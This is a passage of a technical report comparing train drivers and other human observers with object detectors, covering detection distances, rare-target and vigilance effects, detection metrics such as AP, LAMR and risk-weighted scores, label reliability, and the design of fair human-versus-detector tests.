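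### Detection distances on real track

Tagiew and Balaji also collected results from older field experiments. The German results include the 240-metre median for a person in daylight that we used earlier.

| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 240 m | under 60 m |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | under 60 m |
| Car | 300 m | under 60 m |
| 2 m² rectangle, 30% contrast | over 750 m | 180 m |
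| 0.4 m² rectangle, 30% contrast | over 750 m | 60 m |
| 2 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | 500 m | under 60 m |
| 0.4 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | 240 m | under 60 m |

*Median distance at detection in two sets of German field experiments.*

The drivers in the simulators typically noticed even the small brown cube from about 600 metres away, more than twice the field detection distance for a person in daylight. The cubes were wide and solid and appeared suddenly at a set distance, while a real person gradually emerges from the background. A developer who used the simulator results as the human standard would set a much harder target than one who used the field results.

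Drivers see far less at night, and the distance at which they noticed a person did not exceed 60 metres even when the person wore a safety jacket. A train braking at 1 metre per second squared, as assumed earlier, can stop within 60 metres only if it is going slower than about 40 km/h and the driver brakes immediately. At normal line speeds, a driver who first notices a person at that distance at night will usually hit them. A detector that only matches drivers at night would therefore meet a very low standard.

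Detection distances also vary a lot under good conditions. In Russian field experiments with clear air and good light, drivers noticed an adult-sized target at 323 metres on average, but individual distances ranged from 147 to 600 metres. They noticed a child-sized target at 186 metres on average, with a range of 106 to 320 metres.

Japanese accident statistics give much shorter distances, with a median of 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks. These figures underestimate how far drivers can see, because accident records tend to leave out drivers who saw a rock early and stopped in time. A curve may also have hidden some of the rocks until the last moment.

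### Why avoiding a collision is different from detecting a person

Researchers can also measure drivers by how many collisions they prevent. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues estimated that train drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% across all conditions. According to Tagiew and Balaji, the estimate uses two years of accident data from an undisclosed European region, and the 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure is 16% to 40%. Four of the six researchers worked at Futurail, a company in Munich, and they meant the estimate to support the approval of driverless trains. A low estimate for human drivers makes that approval easier to get, so it would be worth having other researchers repeat the analysis on public data.

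Even if the estimate is right, drivers may see more or fewer than 28% of the people on the track. Suppose drivers see 95 of 100 people standing on various tracks, but only 30 of those 95 are far enough away for the train to stop. The drivers' sensitivity is 95%, but their braking prevents 30% of the collisions. A person the driver never noticed may also avoid a collision by stepping off the track before the train arrives.

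After seeing a possible obstacle, a driver must also judge whether to brake. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 train drivers about pictures of possible obstacles. The drivers tried to predict what people would do next. Müller and Schmidt cite earlier interviews in which drivers worried less about track workers, who are trained to get out of the way, than about children. A vehicle already on a level crossing may also be less dangerous than one approaching at speed, because the first will be gone when the train arrives. If a driver sees a person but wrongly expects them to move, and the train hits them, a collision is recorded even though the driver detected the person.

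The 28% figure is therefore the wrong target for a detector's sensitivity. A detector that found only 28% of the people on the track would prevent far fewer than 28% of collisions, because it would find some of those people too late. To compare a detector with the accident record, we would have to simulate the whole sequence from detection through braking to stopping.

### People miss more when targets are rare

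Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly with still images. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

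People could miss more for two reasons. They might become worse at telling targets from background, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets that the person reports, and F is the share of target-free images in which they report a target. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from background. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but it differs from the share of objects found. The criterion, c, works like a detector's threshold, and a higher c means the person reports fewer targets, both real and false.

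Suppose an observer misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of empty images. That gives a d′ of 2.95 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.95 and d′ stays the same, the observer misses 30% of targets but raises false alarms on only 0.8% of empty images. A rise in misses as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found can therefore happen without a loss of ability. The false-alarm rates are invented for this example.

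Experiments since then support this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. The change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

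People also stop looking too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "absent" sooner as targets became rarer. An observer who stops early may miss a target without ever having looked at it.

Training does not protect people from the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which radiologists and airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, but only one helped. They inserted short bursts of images with many targets and told people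 how they had done, which also produced more false alarms.

The size of the effect on a railway is harder to estimate. Targets in most of the low-prevalence experiments appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and real obstacles are much rarer, which should make the effect larger. But the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and drivers rarely get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment with road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. They also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and they could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. I expect drivers to miss a larger share of rare obstacles than of common ones, but these experiments don't support a numerical estimate of the difference.

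A detector's threshold, by contrast, stays where its operators set it, however rarely a target appears. If half the images in a test contain a target, human observers may do considerably better in the test than at work, where targets are rarer, while the detector's sensitivity to the same targets doesn't change.

### Searching a larger area for the same objects

An experiment with aerial photographs suggests that scarcity can also affect people in another way. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to mark small solar panels in photographs of the Negev desert. One photograph covered 0.15 square kilometres and the other covered 4 square kilometres. Both contained the same number of panels, so the panels were about 27 times as sparse in the second. The researchers compared the students' marks with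 a reference standard that several experts had agreed on.

Performance fell when the panels were sparse, mainly because people raised more false alarms. Precision, the share of marks that fell on a real panel, was about 4 percentage points lower (p = 0.043). The share of panels found did not change significantly (p = 0.38). The low-prevalence effect would instead produce more misses and fewer false alarms. The larger photograph may simply have contained more things that looked like panels, such as boilers and striped tarpaulins. With only 24 people, though, a modest rise in misses could easily have gone undetected.

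Misses outnumbered false alarms in both photographs. Six of the students, who averaged 22 months of professional annotation experience, did no better than the rest. Precision improved when the researchers kept only the panels that at least two of three people working separately had marked, and also when three people checked one another's work in turn. Neither method significantly changed the share of panels found.

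### People miss more as time passes

People also become less likely to notice brief signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth showed this in laboratory experiments in 1948 and later, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, this research found that the decline usually sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15. The decline starts sooner when the task is difficult.

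*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but says researchers still have not settled why it happens. As with rare targets, people may lose some of their ability to tell signals from background, or they may become more reluctant to report them. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) notes that the usual tasks often can't distinguish between these explanations, because people raise too few false alarms for a reliable estimate of d′ and c.

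The decline does not apply directly to every inspection job. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in the classic experiments appear only briefly, whereas a radiologist or an airport screener can look at an image for as long as they like. A train driver's task is somewhere in between, because a person on the track stays in view for several seconds but the driver cannot pause the scene to look again.

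The ATO-Sense drives were too short to show how drivers perform over a working day. The longest routes took about 35 minutes, and the whole session, including questionnaires, took about three hours. The drivers rated themselves as alert or fairly alert throughout. Cogan and colleagues warn that reactions could be slower during a seven-hour shift.

### How much one driver varies

Human performance therefore varies with the task, the person and the hour. Cogan and colleagues accounted for size, contrast, speed and protection system, and found that 22% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of reaction time came from differences between drivers and 78% from differences between reactions by the same driver. By their estimates, about a third of a driver's reactions would take more than twice or less than half his typical time for the condition. Some of this variation may come from the scenery,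 because each condition used a single cube at a single spot on the route.

The slow reactions matter most for safety. At DLR, with PZB at 100 km/h, the average reaction time to the small brown cube was 4.7 seconds. The cube looked about as large as an object 1.6 metres wide would from a real cab. An average reaction leaves almost 670 metres, and the train needs about 390 to stop. But the standard deviation was 4.8 seconds. If the logarithms of the times are normally distributed, which Tagiew and Balaji's tests do not settle, about one reaction in 20 would take more than 15 seconds, leaving too little distance to stop.

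Cogan and Milius modelled the Berlin data this way in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, and estimated the probability that a driver has not yet reacted after a given time. Comparing this curve with a detector's would be more useful than comparing their averages. A detector with the same 4.7-second average as the drivers could be safer if it took more than 15 seconds to react only once in 1,000 times, or more dangerous if it did so once in ten.

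## What do the standard detection scores measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance in a single average score, which can hide dangerous errors. The most common is average precision (AP), used for the COCO scores quoted earlier. It combines recall (sensitivity) with precision, the share of reported objects that are real.

### Average precision, step by step

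Suppose a car's camera photographs a street with four pedestrians, and the detector outputs four boxes. The tester sorts the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each box.

| Box | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far | Interpolated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Hit | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | False alarm | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | – |
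| 3 | 0.80 | Hit | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Hit | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision goes up and down along the list, so most benchmarks smooth it. At each level of recall r, they take the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. They then add up these values, each multiplied by the gain in recall:

p_interp(r) = max p(r′) for r′ ≥ r

AP = Σ (r_i − r_{i−1}) p_interp(r_i)

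Each pedestrian found raises recall by 0.25. The first contributes 0.25 × 1.00, the next two contribute 0.25 × 0.75 each, and the fourth, whom the detector never reports, contributes nothing. The total is 0.625.

Other versions of the AP formula give slightly different values. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) defines AP without the smoothing, which gives 0.604 here. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes an 11-point version from two older benchmarks, which gives 0.614.

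None of these versions depends on which pedestrian the detector missed. AP is 0.625 whether that pedestrian was a distant figure on the far pavement or the person standing in front of the car.

AP also uses only the order of the confidence scores. If the detector halved all four scores, AP would stay the same, but an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would get no boxes. False alarms at the bottom of the list also don't lower AP. The detector could add 100 boxes around lamp posts, all with a confidence of 0.55, and its AP would still be 0.625, but a car with a threshold of 0.5 might brake for each one.

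### COCO's average of averages

The main COCO score, mean average precision (mAP), is an average over 80 object types c and ten pass marks τ for intersection over union (IoU), from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05:

mAP = 1/(80 × 10) × Σ_c Σ_τ AP(c, τ)

Many papers call this AP. It gives every object type the same weight, so toothbrushes count as much as people. People make up about 30% of the labelled objects in COCO (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019, *LVIS*) but only 1/80 of the score. If a detector's AP for people fell by 40 points and nothing else changed, its COCO score would fall by half a point, which is less than the difference between the two output branches of YOLO26.

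Only boxes that fit closely meet the strict pass marks. If the three hits in the street example each had an IoU of 0.72, they would meet the five marks up to 0.70 and fail the other five. The average over the ten marks would be 0.31 instead of 0.625, although the boxes would be good enough for braking.

COCO also has separate scores for small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels), medium ones (up to 96 × 96) and large ones. These groups depend on size in the image, which is a poor guide to danger. A person 240 metres away counts as small whether they are in front of a car at 30 km/h, which poses no immediate danger, or a train at 100 km/h, which can no longer stop in time.

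Chance can also affect a ranking by mAP. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (2022) reports that when researchers recalculated the scores on 100 random resamples of the test data, the mAP ranges of different detectors overlapped, so their rankings could easily flip.

### The log-average miss rate for pedestrians

Research on pedestrian detection often uses the log-average miss rate (LAMR) instead. The tester varies the threshold and records the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector misses, at nine rates of false alarms. These run from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates, so lower is better:

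LAMR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln MR(f_i)]

MR(f_i) is the miss rate at the i-th false-alarm rate. The logarithm makes equal proportional changes in miss rate count equally. Halving one of the nine miss rates lowers the score by about 7%, whether it falls from 40% to 20% (20 fewer misses per 100 pedestrians) or from 2% to 1% (one fewer).

Some of the false-alarm rates used to calculate LAMR would be too high for a vehicle that judged each image separately. At ten images a second, the strictest rate means one false alarm every 10 seconds and the loosest means ten every second. A vehicle can discard many false alarms by comparing successive images, but LAMR does not measure how well it does this.

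Researchers usually calculate LAMR on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street photographs. This subset includes only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues give an example in which this rule leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car (*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, 2025, work dating from 2022). They also found that most people in the subset are in the background.

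### Scoring nearby pedestrians separately

Feifel and colleagues used pixel-by-pixel labels to sort the pedestrians into five groups: clearly visible in the foreground, clearly visible in the background, hidden by objects, hidden by other people, and hidden by both. They set the foreground boundary at the distance an automated car would need to stop:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v × t

The first two terms are a margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. The speed v is 30 km/h, the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 (a slippery road), g is gravitational acceleration, and the processing time t is 0.4 seconds. With the last two terms rounded up to whole metres, the result is 22 metres. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in these photographs.

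The boundary depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres away counts as background in this test, although a car at 50 km/h could not stop before reaching them.

Feifel and colleagues also separated false alarms by type. Some boxes have the right centre but the wrong size, and others lie close to a real pedestrian. The rest, which they call ghost detections, have nothing to do with any pedestrian and are the most disruptive, since the car may brake for nobody. For each group of pedestrians P, the miss rate and the new score are:

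MR_P = misses in P / (hits in P + misses in P)

FLAMR_P = exp[(1/9) Σ ln MR_P]

A second version sets the nine thresholds by ghost detections per image instead of by all false alarms. Both versions need special treatment when a detector misses no one at one of the nine points, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The researchers trained 44 networks, 11 for each of four designs. Here are the average scores, in percent:

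| Design | LAMR, "reasonable" pedestrians | FLAMR, foreground | FLAMR, foreground, by ghost detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

*Lower is better; averages from Feifel and colleagues.*

The best design stays first, but FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last by the final measure. Some of these differences are uncertain, since the foreground group contains only 348 pedestrians and the confidence intervals of the top two designs overlap in the last column. Feifel and colleagues also chose the final version of each network by its ordinary LAMR, so the test does not show how well the designs would do if developers chose versions by foreground misses.

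The researchers also found, for each network, the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. At these thresholds, 37 networks found all 348 pedestrians and the other seven missed one each. But even the network with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image. It had the FPN-ResNet-50 design, which has the worst average LAMR. That average does not reflect its advantage at the low thresholds a cautious operator would choose.

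### Weighting objects by the risk of collision

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight instead of sorting objects into groups. They calculate the distance d between the object and the car carrying the sensors, the closest distance r the two would reach if both kept their present velocity, and the time t until then. The tester chooses a limit for each, D, R and T, and converts the three values into weights between 0 and 1:

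κ_d = max(0, 1 − d²/D²), κ_r = max(0, 1 − r²/R²), κ_t = max(0, 1 − t²/T²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car on an exact collision course has r = 0, so κ_r is 1 and the overall weight κ, called the criticality, is also 1. A car 18 metres away that is driving off is weighted only by its distance, so its criticality is 1 − 18²/20² = 0.19.

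These weights replace the plain counts in recall and precision:

Safety-weighted recall = Σ_hits κ′ / (Σ_hits κ + Σ_misses κ)

Reliability-weighted precision = Σ_hits κ / (Σ_hits κ′ + Σ_false alarms κ′)

Here κ uses the object's true position and velocity, κ′ uses the detector's estimates, and both scores are capped at 1. If the detector finds only the approaching car and estimates its movement correctly, safety-weighted recall is 1/1.19 = 0.84. If it finds only the departing car, safety-weighted recall is 0.16. Ordinary recall is 0.5 in both cases. Critical average precision, AP_crit, summarises the two weighted scores over all thresholds, as AP does for ordinary precision and recall.

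The weights can still produce misleading scores. If the detector misses the approaching car but wrongly estimates that the departing one is on a collision course, κ′ is 1 and safety-weighted recall is again 0.84, although reliability-weighted precision falls to 0.19. With the same limits, a car 25 metres ahead, travelling at exactly the same velocity, gets a weight of 0, so missing it doesn't lower safety-weighted recall, even though the car could brake a moment later.

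Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. A detection counted as a hit if its centre was within a set distance of the car's true centre. AP_crit and AP ranked the detectors differently in 567 of the 1,500 combinations when that distance was 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 when it was 4 metres.

The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. At 4 metres, the detector with the highest AP scored 0.889 and another scored 0.886. With limits that the researchers picked to show large changes in rank, the second detector led on AP_crit, 0.929 to 0.926. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance. At 0.5 metres, the two camera-only detectors took the last two places whatever the limits.

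Developers should base the limits on the system's intended use, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend, and should set them before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever of the 1,500 combinations favours their own detector. The method also requires the true position and velocity of every object, which datasets of ordinary photographs such as COCO do not include.

### Adding the severity of an injury

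EPSM, the metric of Gamerdinger and colleagues, also considers how badly a collision would hurt someone. Its criticality C depends mainly on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

C = 1/(1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This gives a value of 0.99 with 1 second to go, 0.5 with 2.5 seconds and 0.01 with 4 seconds. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. Any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres gets the full value of 1.

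The severity I, also between 0 and 1, comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, the models use the car's speed and the person's age. By their formula, a 30-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h has about a 3% chance of dying, and an 80-year-old has about a 29% chance. EPSM converts the injury risks for these two pedestrians into severities of about 0.60 and 0.74. Test images do not normally come with people's ages, so testers would have to assume them.

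EPSM multiplies criticality by severity to get a weight w for each object, and combines the objects like this:

S = 1 − (16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + …)/(16C_0 + 4C_1 + C_2 + …)

The 16 and the 4 are meant to make the worst misses count most. This works only if the most dangerous object comes first, although the paper says to sort the weights in increasing order. Objects that the detector finds must also add nothing to the top line.

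If a detector finds nine of ten cars, with no false alarms, but misses the one about to hit us, its F1 score is 0.95. F1 is a common summary equal to 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). If the missed car has a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and each of the others has a criticality of 0.1, the safety score is 1 − 14.4/17.2 = 0.16.

Gamerdinger and colleagues report a similar contrast in a simulated accident. As an undetected car approached from the left, the safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Their full metric, EPSM, combines this object score with one for lane detection. The object score has no term for false alarms, so a detector could do well on it by reporting objects everywhere. The experiment also used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector, so it does not show whether EPSM would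 change the ranking of real detectors.

All three methods would need major changes for a train. On the road, they give the most weight to close objects, which are large in the image and easier to detect. This is why Ceccarelli and Montecchi's AP_crit was generally higher than AP. A train needs 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and at that distance a person is about 8 pixels tall in images from the camera in the earlier example. If testers weighted rail detections by danger, the objects that are hardest to detect would be among the most important, and the scores would probably fall.

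### How far can the labels be trusted?

Every score so far treats the labels as the truth. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how paid online workers made the COCO labels. Eight workers per image named the types of object present, and eight marked where the objects were. One worker then outlined each object, and three to five others checked the outline.

The researchers compared the first step with the work of seven experts, all co-authors of the paper. The eight workers together found more than any single expert. But the experts often disagreed about whether an object was present, because the image was ambiguous or they understood the category differently.

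Eight workers are very unlikely to all miss an obvious object. If each has a 50% chance of noticing it and they work independently, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. For a faint figure that each worker has only a 10% chance of noticing, it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Lin and colleagues estimated that the workers found over 99% of the object types present, but this average is a poor guide to how often they found the faintest objects.

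The scores also leave out crowds. After workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one type in an image, they marked the rest as a single crowd region. A detector can miss people in that region without losing any points.

Missing labels can even make the worse of two detectors score higher. In the street example, suppose the false alarm was really a fifth pedestrian whom the annotators missed. The detector then found four of five people with no false alarms, so its AP should be 0.80 instead of 0.625. A second detector that reports only the three labeled pedestrians that the first one found would score 0.75 against the faulty labels but 0.60 against correct labels.

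*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports that an inspection of thousands of COCO outlines found imprecise edges, unlabelled objects and wrong categories. The researchers corrected the labels and retested 50 detectors. Those that drew sharper outlines scored higher on the corrected set, so errors in the original labels had lowered their scores.

Gupta and colleagues tried to limit the effect of missing labels on scores in LVIS. For each type of object in an image, checkers recorded whether annotators had labelled every example. The labels were complete in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the scoring still counts misses but ignores apparent false alarms, since some might be real objects without labels.

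People can also disagree about boxes that are not plainly wrong. *RAWDet-7* (2026) redrew the boxes in existing collections and showed 53 people 25 pairs of old and new boxes each, without saying which were new. They preferred the new boxes in about 76% of the comparisons and the old ones in the rest.

### What a human score can show

Few general benchmarks report how well people would score. In *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) had one of their own team carefully label 500 randomly chosen COCO images, then scored his boxes against the official labels as they would a detector's. They compared his score with that of EfficientDet-D7, which they considered one of the best detectors available.

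The human observer did better than EfficientDet-D7 on medium and large objects, but he scored poorly on small ones and had no advantage there. He gave no confidence scores, so he had only one precision value and one recall value for each object size, rather than a precision-recall curve like the detector's. Without a curve, he had no average precision (AP) to compare with the detector's.

The result for small objects has several possible explanations. The participant may have reached the limit of what people can see in these images, or the official labels may contain many errors. The detector also had an advantage, because it had learned from other COCO labels made by the same process and could pick up the annotators' habits, such as which tiny objects they usually leave out. Hosoya and colleagues ask whether detectors have already reached human level on small objects, but the experiment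 cannot answer this, even for the one person who took part.

A larger comparison comes from Meta. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and marks every matching object. They tested it on about 169,000 pairs of images and phrases, and in 84% of them nothing in the image matched the phrase. Because AP ignores whether confidence scores are usable in practice, they fixed the threshold at 0.5 and used another measure:

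cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The first part, pmF1, is the F1 score over all images that contain a match, averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. The second, IL_MCC, is a correlation between −1 and 1 that measures how well the model classifies images as containing a match or not.

People scored 74.0 for boxes and 72.8 for outlines, while SAM 3 scored 55.7 and 54.1. The gap for outlines was 9 points in crowded scenes but 29 points for a set of common names such as "Jeep" and "bunk bed", so some of the gap may reflect differences in vocabulary more than in the ability to see objects.

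The human score depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. Three people labelled each matching phrase, and for each image the researchers took the two whose answers agreed best, treating one as the truth and the other as the answer. On the part of the benchmark with three sets of labels, this gave a score of 76.2 for outlines, compared with 55.5 when two people were picked at random.

The researchers compared SAM 3's answer with all three sets of labels and kept the best result, which favoured the model. Its score against one randomly chosen person's labels would probably be lower, so its 54.1 does not show that it matches the 55.5.

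*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for sorting data-centre hardware, also scores one annotator against another. It separately reports how classifiers did on 782 images that two annotators had put in the same category. Restricting a test this way gives cleaner labels but probably removes many of the hardest images.

Like the consensus labels in the dental studies, all these human scores measure agreement between people. They can reveal an ambiguous task or careless annotators, but very different searchers can also get similar scores. In a hypothetical set of images containing 100 people, 80 are easy to see and 20 are faint. Each annotator finds all the easy ones and, independently, half of the faint ones. The first annotator's 90 finds become the labels, and we score three others against them.

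| Searcher | People really found | Hits by the labels | False alarms by the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 90 | 85 | 5 | 94.4% |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 90 | 10 | 94.7% |
| Detector that misses all faint people | 80 | 80 | 0 | 94.1% |

*Invented example.*

On a benchmark, both detectors would appear to match the human annotator. If the testers had placed the 100 people themselves and knew where each one stood, they would see that the detectors found 90% and 100% of them and the annotator found 80%.

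## How should a test of people against a detector be designed?

Suppose testers place 100 people at known positions along a railway line, film them from a moving train, then show the film to drivers and run a detector on it. The results can still mislead because they may include errors that would not happen on a real train. A driver may miss a distant person because the laboratory monitor's resolution is too low to show them, and the detector may lose points for labelling people "pedestrian" when the scoring program accepts only "person".

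### Performance and competence

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare infants or apes with human adults. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their solution to machines. He separates competence, which is what a person or system can do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular test. For example, babies know something about gravity, since in experiments they stare longer at objects that seem to float, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

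Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, such as blurred vision, or giving people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of answers. Where neither makes sense, testers can adapt the task separately for people and for the machine.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, examine a test that was unfair to machines. Earlier researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered the share of people who were right by 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. Computer-vision programs showed a drop of 0.14 on the same crops, and the researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that a neural network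 could recognise, the network's drop was 0.99.

Tests can be unfair to people too. Firestone mentions programs that beat expert computer game players but have access to the whole map at all times and react faster than any person could. Testers would make the same mistake with train drivers if they gave the detector full-resolution pictures and the drivers compressed copies.

Comparisons can also be biased against machines because critics often overestimate human ability, as Buckner (2019) warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who assumes that drivers can see a person at night from hundreds of metres away might reject a detector that detects people at 100 metres, although the median distance for drivers in the German field experiments was under 60 metres.

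Even a careful comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion about machines in general. Firestone describes nine networks that could barely judge whether two shapes were the same, and argues that this failure reflected a deep difference between people and machines because unfair test conditions could not explain it. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger network on fewer images, and it solved these problems with high accuracy. A test shows what one version of a detector can do, but it is a poor guide to the limits of the next version.

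For safety, performance usually matters more than competence. Poor night vision limits drivers at work as well as in a test, so the test should include it. Similarly, a detector that has to shrink its pictures to run on the train's computer should be tested on the shrunken pictures. Testers should remove limits that exist only in the laboratory and keep those that people and detectors will have in service.

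### The conditions of a fair test

The observers and the detector should examine the same scenes with the same background information, unless one will have more information in actual use. If drivers will know the route and the detector will not, a test on unfamiliar routes does not measure the drivers' normal performance. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) notes that a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave, while an algorithm has only the skills it was trained for.

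Observers and the detector also need comparable practice. The detector may have learned from thousands of images labelled under the same rules as the test, so observers should get practice images with feedback to learn the software and what counts as a mark. Viewing time is harder to equalise, because a network that processes single images has no equivalent of a longer look. Funke and colleagues advise reporting human accuracy together with the viewing time. For a safety claim, the natural choice is to give observers the viewing time, breaks and shift length they normally have at work.

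The mix of images matters as well, since people miss more when targets are rare.

The reference standard should be independent of both the people and the detector being tested. For example, researchers can place people on a track, cut cracks into a test block or examine tissue under a microscope, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image.

The test cases also have to be new to the detector and its developers. PI-CAI, a large study of prostate cancer detection on MRI scans, was designed with unusual care to ensure this. Its 2022 protocol, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI*, criticises an older benchmark of 140 examinations because anyone could download the test images. PI-CAI's organisers kept their test images hidden and ran the developers' programs themselves, without an internet connection. A team could try a new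 version every week on a hidden tuning set, but could enter only one in the final test. Without that limit, teams could have kept submitting versions until one suited the test cases by chance.

The Danish mammography studies showed that the detector's threshold needs the same protection, so the detector's makers should fix the threshold using other images before the test begins.

A detector can meet all these conditions and still succeed for a reason that would not hold for other images. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It got 99.95% right, and people got 88%. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, the network did little better than guessing, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. In their checklist, Funke and colleagues therefore advise testing whether a result holds under other conditions, and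 not assuming that a machine works the way people do because it gives the same answers.

### Results vary with both readers and cases

A reader study usually has several observers examine many cases, which statisticians call a multi-reader multi-case design. Its result would change if the researchers repeated it with other observers, and also if they used other cases. In a simple model, the variance of the observers' average score is

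Var = σ_r²/R + σ_c²/N + σ_e²/(R × N)

Here R is the number of readers and N is the number of cases. The standard deviation σ_r measures how much readers differ in ability, and σ_c measures how much cases differ in difficulty. σ_e measures the remaining variation, such as when a good reader misses an easy tumour.

Suppose readers find 80% of tumours on average, with σ_r = 8 percentage points, σ_c = 30 and σ_e = 25. These are the resulting margins of error:

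| Readers | Cases with a tumour | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ± 9.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | ± 7.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | ± 6.9 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | ± 4.0 points |

*Invented example.*

In a test with five readers and 100 cases, using four times as many readers would reduce the margin of error more than using ten times as many cases. Even a million cases would leave a margin of 7 points, because the five readers might be unusually good or bad. Treating five readings of 100 cases as 500 independent results would give a margin of 3.5 points instead of 9.4. Testing the detector on the same cases as the readers cancels out some of the variation in difficulty, since hard cases tend to be hard for both, but it doesn't cancel out the variation between readers.

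In a fully crossed study, every reader examines every case. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* (2025) used this design to compare ways of reading scans, one of them with AI assistance, but had only three radiologists and 105 patients. Larger studies often use a split-plot design, in which groups of readers examine separate blocks of cases. Each reader spends less time on the study, and the researchers can recruit more readers.

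### Scoring the location as well

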